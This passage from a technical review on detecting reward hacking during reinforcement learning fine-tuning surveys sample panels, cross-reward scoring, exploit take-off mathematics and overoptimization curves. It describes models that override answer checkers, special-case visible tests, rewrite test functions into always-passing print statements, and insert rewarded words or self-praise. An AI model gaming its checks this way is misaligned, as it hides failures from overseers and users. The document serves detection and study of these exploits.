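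Whether one seed shows this depends on luck, because image generators often get such prompts wrong even before fine-tuning. Suppose the share of pictures with exactly four wolves falls from 60% to 40%, and every seed that failed before still fails. A single seed then has a 20% chance of showing the loss. With eight independent seeds, the chance that at least one shows it is 83%. The developer also needs the starting model's pictures from the same seeds to tell which failures are new.

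When the number of images is fixed, covering more prompts leaves fewer seeds for each. A panel of 64 images can cover 64 prompts with one seed each, which suits a search for strange artefacts and shared styles. It can instead cover 16 prompts with four seeds each, which samples fewer prompts but can also reveal a loss of variety within a prompt.

### Scoring the panel with other reward models

People tire of looking at pictures and can easily miss a slow decline, so a developer can also score the same panel with reward models that aren't used in training. Zhang and colleagues call this test cross-reward generalization, and they plot the outside score against the training reward. Both should rise if the model is really improving. If the outside score falls, or rises only slowly, the model may be exploiting its reward. Plotting against reward instead of training steps also allows a fair comparison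 between fast and slow methods.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues ran Black and colleagues' method with 100 weight updates per round instead of 2. The reward rose faster for the same number of images, but the outside scores showed more overoptimization, where further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would have preferred the faster version.

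In an earlier, smaller comparison of this kind, Black and colleagues trained a model on four prompts with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and scored 50 pictures per prompt with the aesthetic predictor. Within 25,000 scored pictures, or about 98 rounds of training, the aesthetic score had dropped for "four wolves in the park", with no comparable drop for the other three prompts. Averaging over all the prompts could have hidden the drop, so outside scores are best kept separate for each prompt.

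The main objection is that the outside model may share the flaw. A second model that reads writing in pictures might accept "sixx ttutttas" just as LLaVA did. Many reward models also share components. The aesthetic predictor, for example, applies a simple formula to the output of an encoder called CLIP, which CLIPScore also uses. If CLIP does not register an artefact, neither score can reflect it. Tighkhorshid and colleagues therefore do not count CLIP similarity as independent evidence when CLIP was part of the training reward.

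Adding encoders helps because a change to the picture then goes undetected only if all of them miss it, but four encoders with 1,000 numbers each would still miss changes in at least 782,432 of the 786,432 independent directions. Tighkhorshid and colleagues' four-encoder reward gave the best FID of the 14 rewards they tried, but they describe it as only a partial remedy for exploitation.

He and colleagues' results show that one outside score can miss a problem that another detects. In the objects task, ordinary training made the pictures noisy and lowered HPSv3 from 9.70 to 6.73, but it slightly raised CLIPScore, from 28.2 to 28.4. CLIPScore can also miss improvement. In Tighkhorshid and colleagues' best run, it barely moved, from 0.3041 to 0.3043, while FID improved from 31.45 to 26.36.

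Outside scores can also raise false alarms, because each is biased toward certain kinds of pictures. The highest-rated pictures in the aesthetic predictor's training data are mostly artworks, so a model that learns to produce plain, legible shop signs might score lower for that reason alone. A drop in one score is a reason to look at the pictures, and it is more worrying if scoring models built in different ways also show a drop. For counting, a program that detects and counts objects would be a better check on LLaVA than another model that writes descriptions.

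He and colleagues use disagreement between reward models to find individual suspicious pictures:

suspicion = share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward − average share that it beats on the other reward models

Comparing ranks works even though the models use different scales. If a picture scores higher than 90% of the batch on legible text, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, its suspicion score is 0.90 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.65. The pictures that GARDO flagged this way had high training rewards and very low scores from the other models. A developer could sort a panel by the same formula and look at the top few pictures first.

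GARDO goes further and uses the suspicion score to decide which pictures to penalise in training. The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward therefore influence what the model learns, so their scores are no longer an independent test of it. The GARDO paper also reports scores from two preference models, HPSv3 and PickScore, that play no role in the penalty. A developer who acts on outside scores during a run also needs to hold some back for independent testing.

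## How fast an exploit spreads during training

The early warning depends on an exploit appearing in the samples well before it dominates (premise 3). Several groups have tested this directly by recording the exploit rate throughout training. In some runs an exploit went from rare to dominant in about 20 steps, while in others it was still climbing slowly after 100. These figures also depend on the definition of onset, which differs between studies.

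### What counts as onset

Deng and colleagues' threshold of half the rollouts marks when exploitation becomes dominant, which is far too late for a warning. A developer could set the threshold at 2% instead. On the simplest take-off curve, derived below, the exploitation rate passes 2% about 39 steps before it reaches 50%.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid relying on a single threshold. Their test bed, CHERRL, uses a language model as a judge that scores answers against written criteria. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The score without the bonus stands in for the true reward. At each step they calculate

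gap = average score with the bonus − average score without it

prevalence = share of answers with the feature, among answers that score at least 0.99 with the bonus

Onset is the first step at which the gap and the prevalence, each averaged over five neighbouring steps, both reach their thresholds. The researchers try three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), and each of the twelve combinations gives a step. They take the most frequent step as the onset and report the earliest and latest as an interval.

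Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers received it, and a gap of 0.12 means 24%. Onset in CHERRL therefore comes at a much lower exploit rate than in Deng and colleagues' runs. The prevalence figure is higher than the rate among all answers would be, because an answer without the bonus needs a nearly perfect score to be counted, while an answer with it needs only 0.49 from the first judge.

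People can recognise the change too. Five of the paper's authors rated the feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from before, around and after onset, without knowing which step each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and on 34 of the other 35 they differed by only one level. However, they knew which feature to look for, unlike a developer watching for an unknown exploit.

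### The mathematics of take-off

Suppose a model exploits the reward on a certain prompt with probability *p*. The odds of an exploit are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The simplest assumption is that every training step multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the log-odds rise by a constant amount *c*:

log-odds after *t* steps = starting log-odds + *ct*

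Solving for the probability gives an S-shaped curve, where *p*₀ is the starting probability:

*p* after *t* steps = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀) × e^(−*ct*))

If *c* is 0.1, the odds grow by about 10.5% per step. An exploit then takes 23 steps to go from 0.1% to 1% and another 46 to reach 50%. It spends 47 of those 69 steps below 10%.

This assumption has a basis in theory. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the natural policy gradient, a training method, multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on how far the option's reward is above or below average. With two options and a constant difference in reward, the log-odds of the higher-reward option rise in a straight line.

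Ordinary gradient methods are slower while the exploit is rare, because the model has to produce an exploit before it can learn from it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the general rule for plain gradient ascent. For a single exploit competing with everything else, it reduces to

rise in log-odds per step ∝ *p*(1 − *p*)

GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, this division turns the right-hand side into √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is much larger when *p* is small. In practice groups are small, and many contain no exploit at all. The probability that all *G* rollouts in a group get the same reward, and so have no effect on training,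 is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

For an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and groups of 16, that is 98%.

The table shows how many steps each stage takes under these rules. The rows are comparable because they share the assumption that the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step once the exploit rate is 50%.

| Update rule | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rise in log-odds | 23 | 24 | 22 |
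| GRPO, very large groups | 220 | 72 | 27 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 1,100 | 130 | 28 |
| Plain policy gradient | 2,300 | 240 | 33 |

The first stage takes about 100 times as long in the last row as in the first, but the climb from 10% to 50% takes only 1.5 times as long. An exploit that has stayed rare for a thousand steps can therefore still become dominant within a few dozen more steps.

Real training will not follow any row exactly, because an exploit that succeeds on one prompt usually becomes more likely on others, and because optimisers such as AdamW, which Deng and colleagues used, rescale the updates. Bay and Yearick tested their formulas on 6,000 simulated prompts that did not influence one another. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without the division. The simulation concerned correct answers, but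 a reward that scores an exploit the same as a correct answer would reinforce both in the same way.

### Planted keywords

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 100 steps and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The study is small, and the company published it to launch a programme of free credits for similar experiments. But the exploit is easy to count, since the word is either in the text or not.

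In one experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

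Even "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with ancient forests, appeared in nearly half the stories by the end. Prime Intellect concludes that no nonzero starting rate is low enough to be safe, and that rare exploits only take longer to spread. The experiment cannot show this for exploits much rarer than the ones it tested. All the starting rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" appeared once, twice and three times in 640 stories. These counts are too low to establish which of the three words was rarest.

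The results agree with the theory in one respect, which is that rare words clearly had a slower start. "Tuesday" took about nine times as long as "forgotten", but would have taken less than three times as long if the log-odds had risen at the same constant rate for every word. The square-root rule predicts eight times and the plain policy gradient predicts 39. Because the starting rates are so uncertain, the close match to the square-root rule could be luck.

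In other runs, the model had to write short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas", with a hidden reward for the word "silver". The share of texts with "silver" stayed near zero, then rose to about half in roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward within each group of rollouts peaked within two steps of the word reaching half the texts.

A reward that is given with probability *p*, and otherwise not given, has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks when *p* is 50%. A developer who waits for the peak gets no lead time before Deng and colleagues' onset. The variance starts to rise earlier, but it depends only on the exploit rate, so it adds no information for a developer who can already count exploits.

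The difficulty of the visible task also affected the speed. "Silver" reached half the texts in 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, which it almost never managed. With a single very easy rule, it took 47 steps. It took longest, 77 steps, with seven rules and partial credit, which let the model keep improving. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the exploit spreads fastest when the model has little left to gain from the visible task, either because the task is too hard or because the model has already mastered it.

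Banning the letter "v", which should have discouraged "silver", also made the exploit spread more. Prime Intellect attributes this to the same cause, since the ban made the visible task harder. These comparisons give one figure per setting without showing how much repeated runs vary, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

### Why repeated runs differ

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how much chance matters. They trained very small language models on a text puzzle in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another, such as a hammer. Switching is the right behavior here, not an exploit, but the training algorithm reinforces any rare action that earns a reward.

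When switching was rare at the start, 138 of 210 runs learned it for none of the nine puzzle rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for only some. In one run, the model's probability of switching on a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried switching on that rule during training. If exploits generalise in the same way, one could appear on many panel prompts at about the same time, including prompts on which the model never found it in training.

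The researchers could predict which runs would take off from the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches tools and wins. They calculated it from the model before training:

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*]

Here *q* is the probability that a single attempt switches and wins, and *N* is the number of attempts in the group. Runs with about 35 expected successful groups had a 50% chance of taking off. The chance was 10% with 10 expected successful groups and 90% with 80.

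Deng and colleagues' default is 16 groups of 16 rollouts per step. With that setting, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per rollout would appear in about one group every four steps and would need about 140 steps to reach 35 groups. At 1 in 10,000, it would need about 1,400 steps. The figure of 35 comes from toy models, and the researchers found that it changes with the learning rate, optimiser and model size.

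Luck matters even more for a rarer exploit. If an exploit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each rollout, a model trained with 256 rollouts per step would first produce it after 390 steps on average. But a quarter of runs would produce it before step 115, and another quarter only after step 540.

Deng and colleagues measured this variation in 325 runs with 33 recipes, where a recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. For eight recipes, they repeatedly split ten runs into two sets of five and used one set's median onset to predict the other's. The average error was 23.5%. The error was 45% when the prompts most prone to exploits came last, and 9% when the easiest prompts came first. One recipe with a low learning rate had an error of zero, probably because most of its runs never reached onset and so were counted as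 reaching it at the final step. Without that recipe, the average error was 27%.

Onset came earlier in Deng and colleagues' runs when they used more rollouts per prompt. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups made take-off less likely. Only one of ten runs took off with groups of 256, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4 or 16. The results are compatible because Deng and colleagues increased the total number of rollouts, which gave the model more chances to find the exploit, while Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups.

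### The starting rate as a guide

Prime Intellect's more common keywords mostly took off sooner, but Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher exploit rate before training could take much longer to reach onset. Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, whereas Deng and colleagues also compared different models and recipes. In the simplest version of the mathematics,

steps to 50% = −starting log-odds / *c*

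The starting rate determines the numerator, but the training recipe affects *c*. A model that starts at 5% with *c* at 0.03 takes 98 steps, while one that starts at 0.5% with *c* at 0.1 takes only 53. The exploit rate in the first panel therefore predicts onset poorly unless the developer also knows how fast the rate is growing.

A fault that is rare in early samples can spread more than a common one. In one of Deng and colleagues' loopholes, the reward checks only the examples printed in the prompt. Many early solutions that passed only those examples were genuine attempts that were wrong. Solutions that just listed the expected outputs were much rarer at first, but they eventually took over.

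*Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports that an exploit can change form as it spreads to other tasks. In its training environment, the models learned to override the program that checks their answers. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the models instead wrote special cases for the visible tests. One model, Qwen3-8B, did this in 3% of cases before reinforcement learning and 17% afterwards.

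Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack to predict the onset of exploitation without running the full training. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At every simulated step, it draws rollouts, then adjusts the log-odds for all prompts according to effects learned from real runs. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter one. Its median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe.

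SimHack's advantage is smaller when predicting early onsets, which matter most to a developer who needs time to respond. For the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset, its error was 7.9%, against 8.3% for five real runs, on a measure that penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. SimHack is more useful for comparing recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four prompt orders, which delayed onset in real training by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy prompts tended to make onset earlier, possibly because the hard prompts then came together at the end, when few honest solutions competed with the exploit.

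### Late exploits can still spread quickly

Wang and colleagues used CHERRL to compare different exploits in the same model, Qwen3-4B. They rewarded four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that, early in training, the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

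| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closing remarks | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
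| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Self-praise on health questions took 460 steps to appear, then went from the lowest pair of thresholds to the highest in six steps. A developer can therefore tell little from a long clean record about how much time they will have once an exploit appears. The model trained with the self-praise bonus also did worse on a health benchmark, scoring 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

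Wang and colleagues argue that an exploit appears early when the exploited feature tends to occur in good answers, because training then reinforces the feature along with the quality. When the feature occurs mostly in poor answers, their lower scores work against it. Within each task, the order in which the exploits appear matches this explanation exactly.

Their tests with other bonus sizes fit less well. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the three-part format on instructions had a higher odds ratio than the particular phrases on health questions, yet its onset came more than 180 steps later. The odds ratio also does not measure how common a feature is. The researchers suggest that rarity explains the lack of exploitation in two settings, friendly remarks on instructions and the fixed format on health questions.

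The fixed format was also unusually slow to spread after onset. Its prevalence took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whereas the particular phrases on health questions went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format's difficulty. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the others. Doubling the bonus to 1.0 hardly changed the format's speed, but it moved the onset of the format from step 301 to 262 and that of the phrases from step 91 to 70.

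### An exploit that recedes and returns

In the examples so far, the exploit rate stayed near zero and then rose. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a different pattern, with three phases, in two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used programming problems and a reward like Deng and colleagues', and let the models rewrite the function that tests their solutions. The three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

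- *Steps 0 to 10:* many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The models wrote real test cases that their own solutions could not pass.
- *Steps 10 to 25:* the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, usually without success.
- *From about step 25:* they began rewriting the tests again, now replacing them with print statements that always succeed. This version soon dominated.

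Test-rewriting declines at first because a failed rewrite earns no more reward than a failed honest attempt, while some honest attempts succeed and are reinforced. A test that only prints a message always passes, so once the model finds it, training reinforces that instead. The overall rate of test-rewriting thus combines a common exploit that failed with a rare one that worked.

Wu and Tang tested what makes the exploit return by limiting how many correct solutions per step could count towards training. The lower the limit, the sooner the exploit came back. When they replaced the hard problems with easier ones, one of the two models kept solving them legitimately, and the exploit never returned in that model.

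This fits Prime Intellect's explanation. In GRPO, honest solutions compete with an exploit by reducing its advantage. If one rollout in a group of 16 uses the exploit, its advantage is +3.87 when the other 15 fail, but +0.88 when eight of them solve the problem honestly.

A developer watching a panel would have had about 25 steps' warning from the first checkpoints, if they had taken failed attempts seriously. A detector that counted only successful exploits would have missed most of the early attempts. A developer who noticed those attempts might also have relaxed too soon when they became less frequent.

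### When gradual and abrupt describe the same curve

The same rise in an exploit can look gradual or abrupt depending on how often the developer checks for it. Suppose an exploit starts at a rate of 0.1% and its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the developer sees rates of 0.1%, 13% and 96%, which looks like a sudden jump. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the rates from step 30 to step 80 are 2%, 5%, 13%, 29%, 52% and 75%. A chart of the log-odds shows a straight line in both cases.

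The exploits measured so far spread at very different speeds. The table shows the rise in log-odds per step for three of them, and how long each would take to go from 5% to 50% at that rate. Steps are not strictly comparable between studies because the studies used different batch sizes and learning rates. Wang and colleagues' prevalence figures also cover only high-scoring answers.

| Exploit | Measured rise | Log-odds per step | Steps from 5% to 50% |
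|---|---|---|---|
| "Midnight" (Prime Intellect) | 1.56% to 50% in 18 steps | 0.23 | 13 |
| Particular phrases, health questions (Wang and colleagues) | 20% to 60% in 18 steps | 0.10 | 30 |
| Fixed format, instructions (Wang and colleagues) | 20% to 30% in 140 steps | 0.004 | 760 |

With checkpoints every ten steps, a developer who notices "midnight" in 5% of stories has one more checkpoint before it reaches half of them. For the phrases, the developer would have about three. With checkpoints every 50 steps, both exploits could go from nearly invisible to dominant between one checkpoint and the next, but the fixed format would still appear to spread gradually.

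A truly abrupt change would also show up as a jump in the exploit's log-odds, no matter how closely the developer spaced the checkpoints. While the exploit is still too rare to appear in samples, a developer could detect such a jump only by measuring the probability the model assigns to examples of the exploit written in advance.

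## Overoptimization curves, phase transitions and grokking

Most of the take-offs measured so far come from small models and from loopholes that researchers created on purpose. People who argue about whether exploits arrive gradually or abruptly often cite three better-known results. In overoptimization, the true reward rises and then falls along a smooth curve. In some simulations, behaviour changes sharply between a smaller model and a larger one, which researchers call a phase transition. In grokking, a network abruptly begins to generalise long after learning its training examples. These results measure different things, and the phase transitions come from comparing finished models rather than following one model through training.

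### A smooth curve with a flat top

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score served as the proxy reward, and the large model's score served as the true reward.

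They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence:

KL = average over the fine-tuned model's outputs of ln(probability under the fine-tuned model / probability under the starting model)

Its unit is the nat. Gao and colleagues use the square root of this number as a distance, *d*. In reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward over the starting model followed

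R(*d*) = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

α − β ln *d* − β = 0, so ln *d* = α/β − 1

At that distance the bracketed term in the formula equals β, so the highest true reward is β times *d*. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.3, the peak comes at a distance of about 10.3, with a true reward of about 3.1.

The researchers also tried generating many outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. The true reward then followed a quadratic, *d* × (α − β*d*). The table compares the two formulas. Its percentages hold for any positive α and β.

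| Distance as a share of the distance at the peak | True reward, reinforcement learning | True reward, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% of the peak | 44% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 96% | 91% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The distance, which is the square root of KL, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so the table also indicates roughly when in training the true reward rises and falls. If the true reward peaks at step 500, it stays within about 5% of its maximum from step 350 to step 665.

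A change that small is very hard to see in samples. On Gao and colleagues' scale, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, so a 5% decline from a peak of 3.1 is about 0.15. If a developer draws 64 independent samples at each of two checkpoints, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.18. Sampling noise would obscure the decline even if the developer could measure every sample's true reward exactly, which somebody reading the samples can't do.

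The slowdown before the peak is easier to detect. In the same example, one more unit of distance adds 0.7 to the true reward when *d* is 1, but only 0.21 at half the peak distance. The proxy reward keeps climbing, so the gap between the two widens well before the true reward falls.

A gap does not prove exploitation, though. Suppose the proxy is simply the true reward plus independent noise, and both have a normal distribution. Outputs with high proxy scores will then partly be lucky ones:

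expected gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. The true reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so noise of this kind cannot explain a decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula is least reliable at the start of training, when an early warning would be most useful. Its slope is infinite at a distance of zero, and they say the formula probably does not hold there.

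### Later work on overoptimization

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model. These methods train directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. When the settings let a model move far from its starting point, summary quality peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined.

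The training loss had little relation to the quality of the summaries, so it was almost no help in finding the best checkpoint. This is a reason to look at outputs, but their length alone can mislead. Models trained this way tend to write longer and longer answers, which is easy to see on a panel. When Rafailov and colleagues used a version of the training method that corrects for length, the models still overoptimized. A developer who checks only that answers are not getting longer could therefore miss the decline.

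Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. The table shows that they differ in how flat the peak is and how fast the true reward falls afterwards. The general shape is therefore better established than the exact lead time a developer could calculate from it.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed, their answer is roughly

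largest possible gain in true reward ∝ √(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

The researchers trained reward models on datasets spanning that range, and the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. A formula with ln *M* instead of its square root did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed language model rather than fine-tuning one against these rewards, so their results concern how far optimisation can usefully go, not what happens from one checkpoint to the next. The limits may not transfer directly to reinforcement learning,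 since Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL than selecting outputs does.

Many developers add a penalty to the reward based on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, to keep the two close. In Gao and colleagues' runs, this penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward without a measurable gain in true reward, so the proxy reward curve made the model look better than it was. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

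### One exploit inside an average

Overoptimization curves show an average over many prompts and many kinds of flaw, so a curve that looks smooth can include abrupt changes on some prompts. Suppose a model finds a new exploit every 50 steps, 20 in all. Each works on a different 5% of prompts, spreads to all of those prompts within 20 steps, and lowers their true reward by 1. The average true reward then falls by only 0.05 every 50 steps, or by 1 over 1,000 steps, which looks like a steady slope on a chart of the whole run.

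This also happens in ordinary language model training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes POLCA, a method that groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways. POLCA has revealed concepts that a model learned abruptly at identifiable points, although the overall loss curve showed nothing unusual at those times. A developer who follows only a panel's average score could miss abrupt changes in the same way.

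KL has this weakness too. If training changes only how often a model uses an exploit, from *p*₀ to *p*, and leaves everything else about its outputs alone, then

KL = *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))

Raising the exploit rate from 0.1% to 1% requires a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats. Raising it from 0.1% to 50% requires 2.8 nats, or a distance of 1.7. The true reward in the earlier example peaked at a distance of 10.3, so an exploit could appear in half the outputs while the average curve still predicts improvement. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence.

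### Phase transitions between model sizes

The usual evidence for abrupt exploitation comes from Pan and colleagues. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing, and varied the agents' number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger agents had a lower true reward. For four of those five (three in traffic and one in the pandemic), the true reward dropped sharply at a particular size.

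In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, and average speed was the proxy for short commutes. Small agents let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp never finished their commutes.

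The pandemic agent's proxy included health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but a real government that did the same might face unrest.

Each point on these graphs is a separate agent at the end of its training. The jump is between two agents of different sizes, so the graphs do not show how the larger one came to stop its cars. It might have stopped them slightly more often after each of a thousand updates, or switched within ten. A panel would give plenty of warning of the gradual change but very little of the sudden one.

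Pan and colleagues varied the length of training for only one proxy. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, the intended objective was to survive as long as possible while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. The true reward at first improved along with the proxy and later declined. For what appears to be the same proxy, they list no drop in true reward as model size increases. The effect of model size may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of longer training, even for the same proxy.

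Phase transitions matter to a developer who tests a reward on a small model before training a large one. The small model's panel may show no exploit because that model is not capable of it. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites Pan and colleagues' work as showing that 30% more parameters can be enough to cause reward hacking. The full-sized run therefore needs its own panel, starting from its first checkpoint.

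### Jumps that come from the way people keep score

The choice of measurement can also produce a jump. In 2022, researchers reported that language models seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly as they grew. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scores, such as whether an answer exactly matched the correct one. As Barez and colleagues summarise the argument, exact-match accuracy can change abruptly while the probability of the correct answer improves smoothly.

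*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives an example. Suppose the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 1% to 45% on every question in a test, but some wrong answer always remains slightly more probable. If the test counts only the most probable answer, the model's accuracy stays at zero throughout. A small further improvement could then take it to 100%.

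An exploit that needs several steps can create the same impression. To fake a test, a model might have to define a function, give it the right name, make it accept the right inputs and make it return the right value. The table shows how often a model completes such an exploit if each step has the same, independent chance of success.

| Chance of getting each step right | Complete exploits with 5 steps | Complete exploits with 10 steps |
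|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

When the model gets each step right half the time, a detector that counts only complete ten-step exploits finds one in about 1,000 outputs. A person reading the same outputs would see an average of five correct steps in each. The failed test rewrites in Wu and Tang's runs were partial exploits of this kind.

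A fixed-seed sample either shows an exploit or doesn't, so a single row of samples will nearly always make an exploit look abrupt. With seed B in the earlier example, the output switched to a new function when the probability of that choice was still only 20%. To find out whether the change was gradual, a developer has to count exploits over many seeds or measure their probability directly.

Turning off random sampling makes the problem worse, because the model then always takes the most probable option. Suppose a model has two options on a prompt, and the log-odds of the exploit rise by 0.1 per step from a starting probability of 0.1%. With random sampling, 64 outputs would contain about six exploits by step 47. Without it, the model would give the honest answer through step 69 and the exploit from step 70 onwards, so the panel would be perfectly repeatable but give no warning before the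 switch.

Some jumps remain even with better measurement. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations, including within single training runs. In Pan and colleagues' traffic result, average commute time is a continuous measure, but it still rose sharply between model sizes because stopping on the ramp is a different strategy from merging slowly.

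Zhao suggests a stricter test for calling a jump a phase transition. Researchers should identify a second quantity, separate from the score being explained, that is low before the change and high after it. They should also connect it to a mechanism and check whether the change gets sharper as the model or dataset grows. The distinction matters to a developer with a panel because a finer measurement would have given more time with the ten-step exploit, but might not with an agent that discovers a new strategy.

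### Hidden progress in grokking

Grokking seems to offer a way around this difficulty, because a network can change internally long before its answers suddenly change. To study it, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered all of those correctly, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, or epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

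The loss on unseen pairs, a continuous measure, also stayed high and then fell suddenly, so an all-or-nothing score does not explain this jump.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, much as a clock hand moves past twelve and starts again. It does this on several circles at once, at five different frequencies. The researchers then went back to earlier checkpoints with two progress measures:

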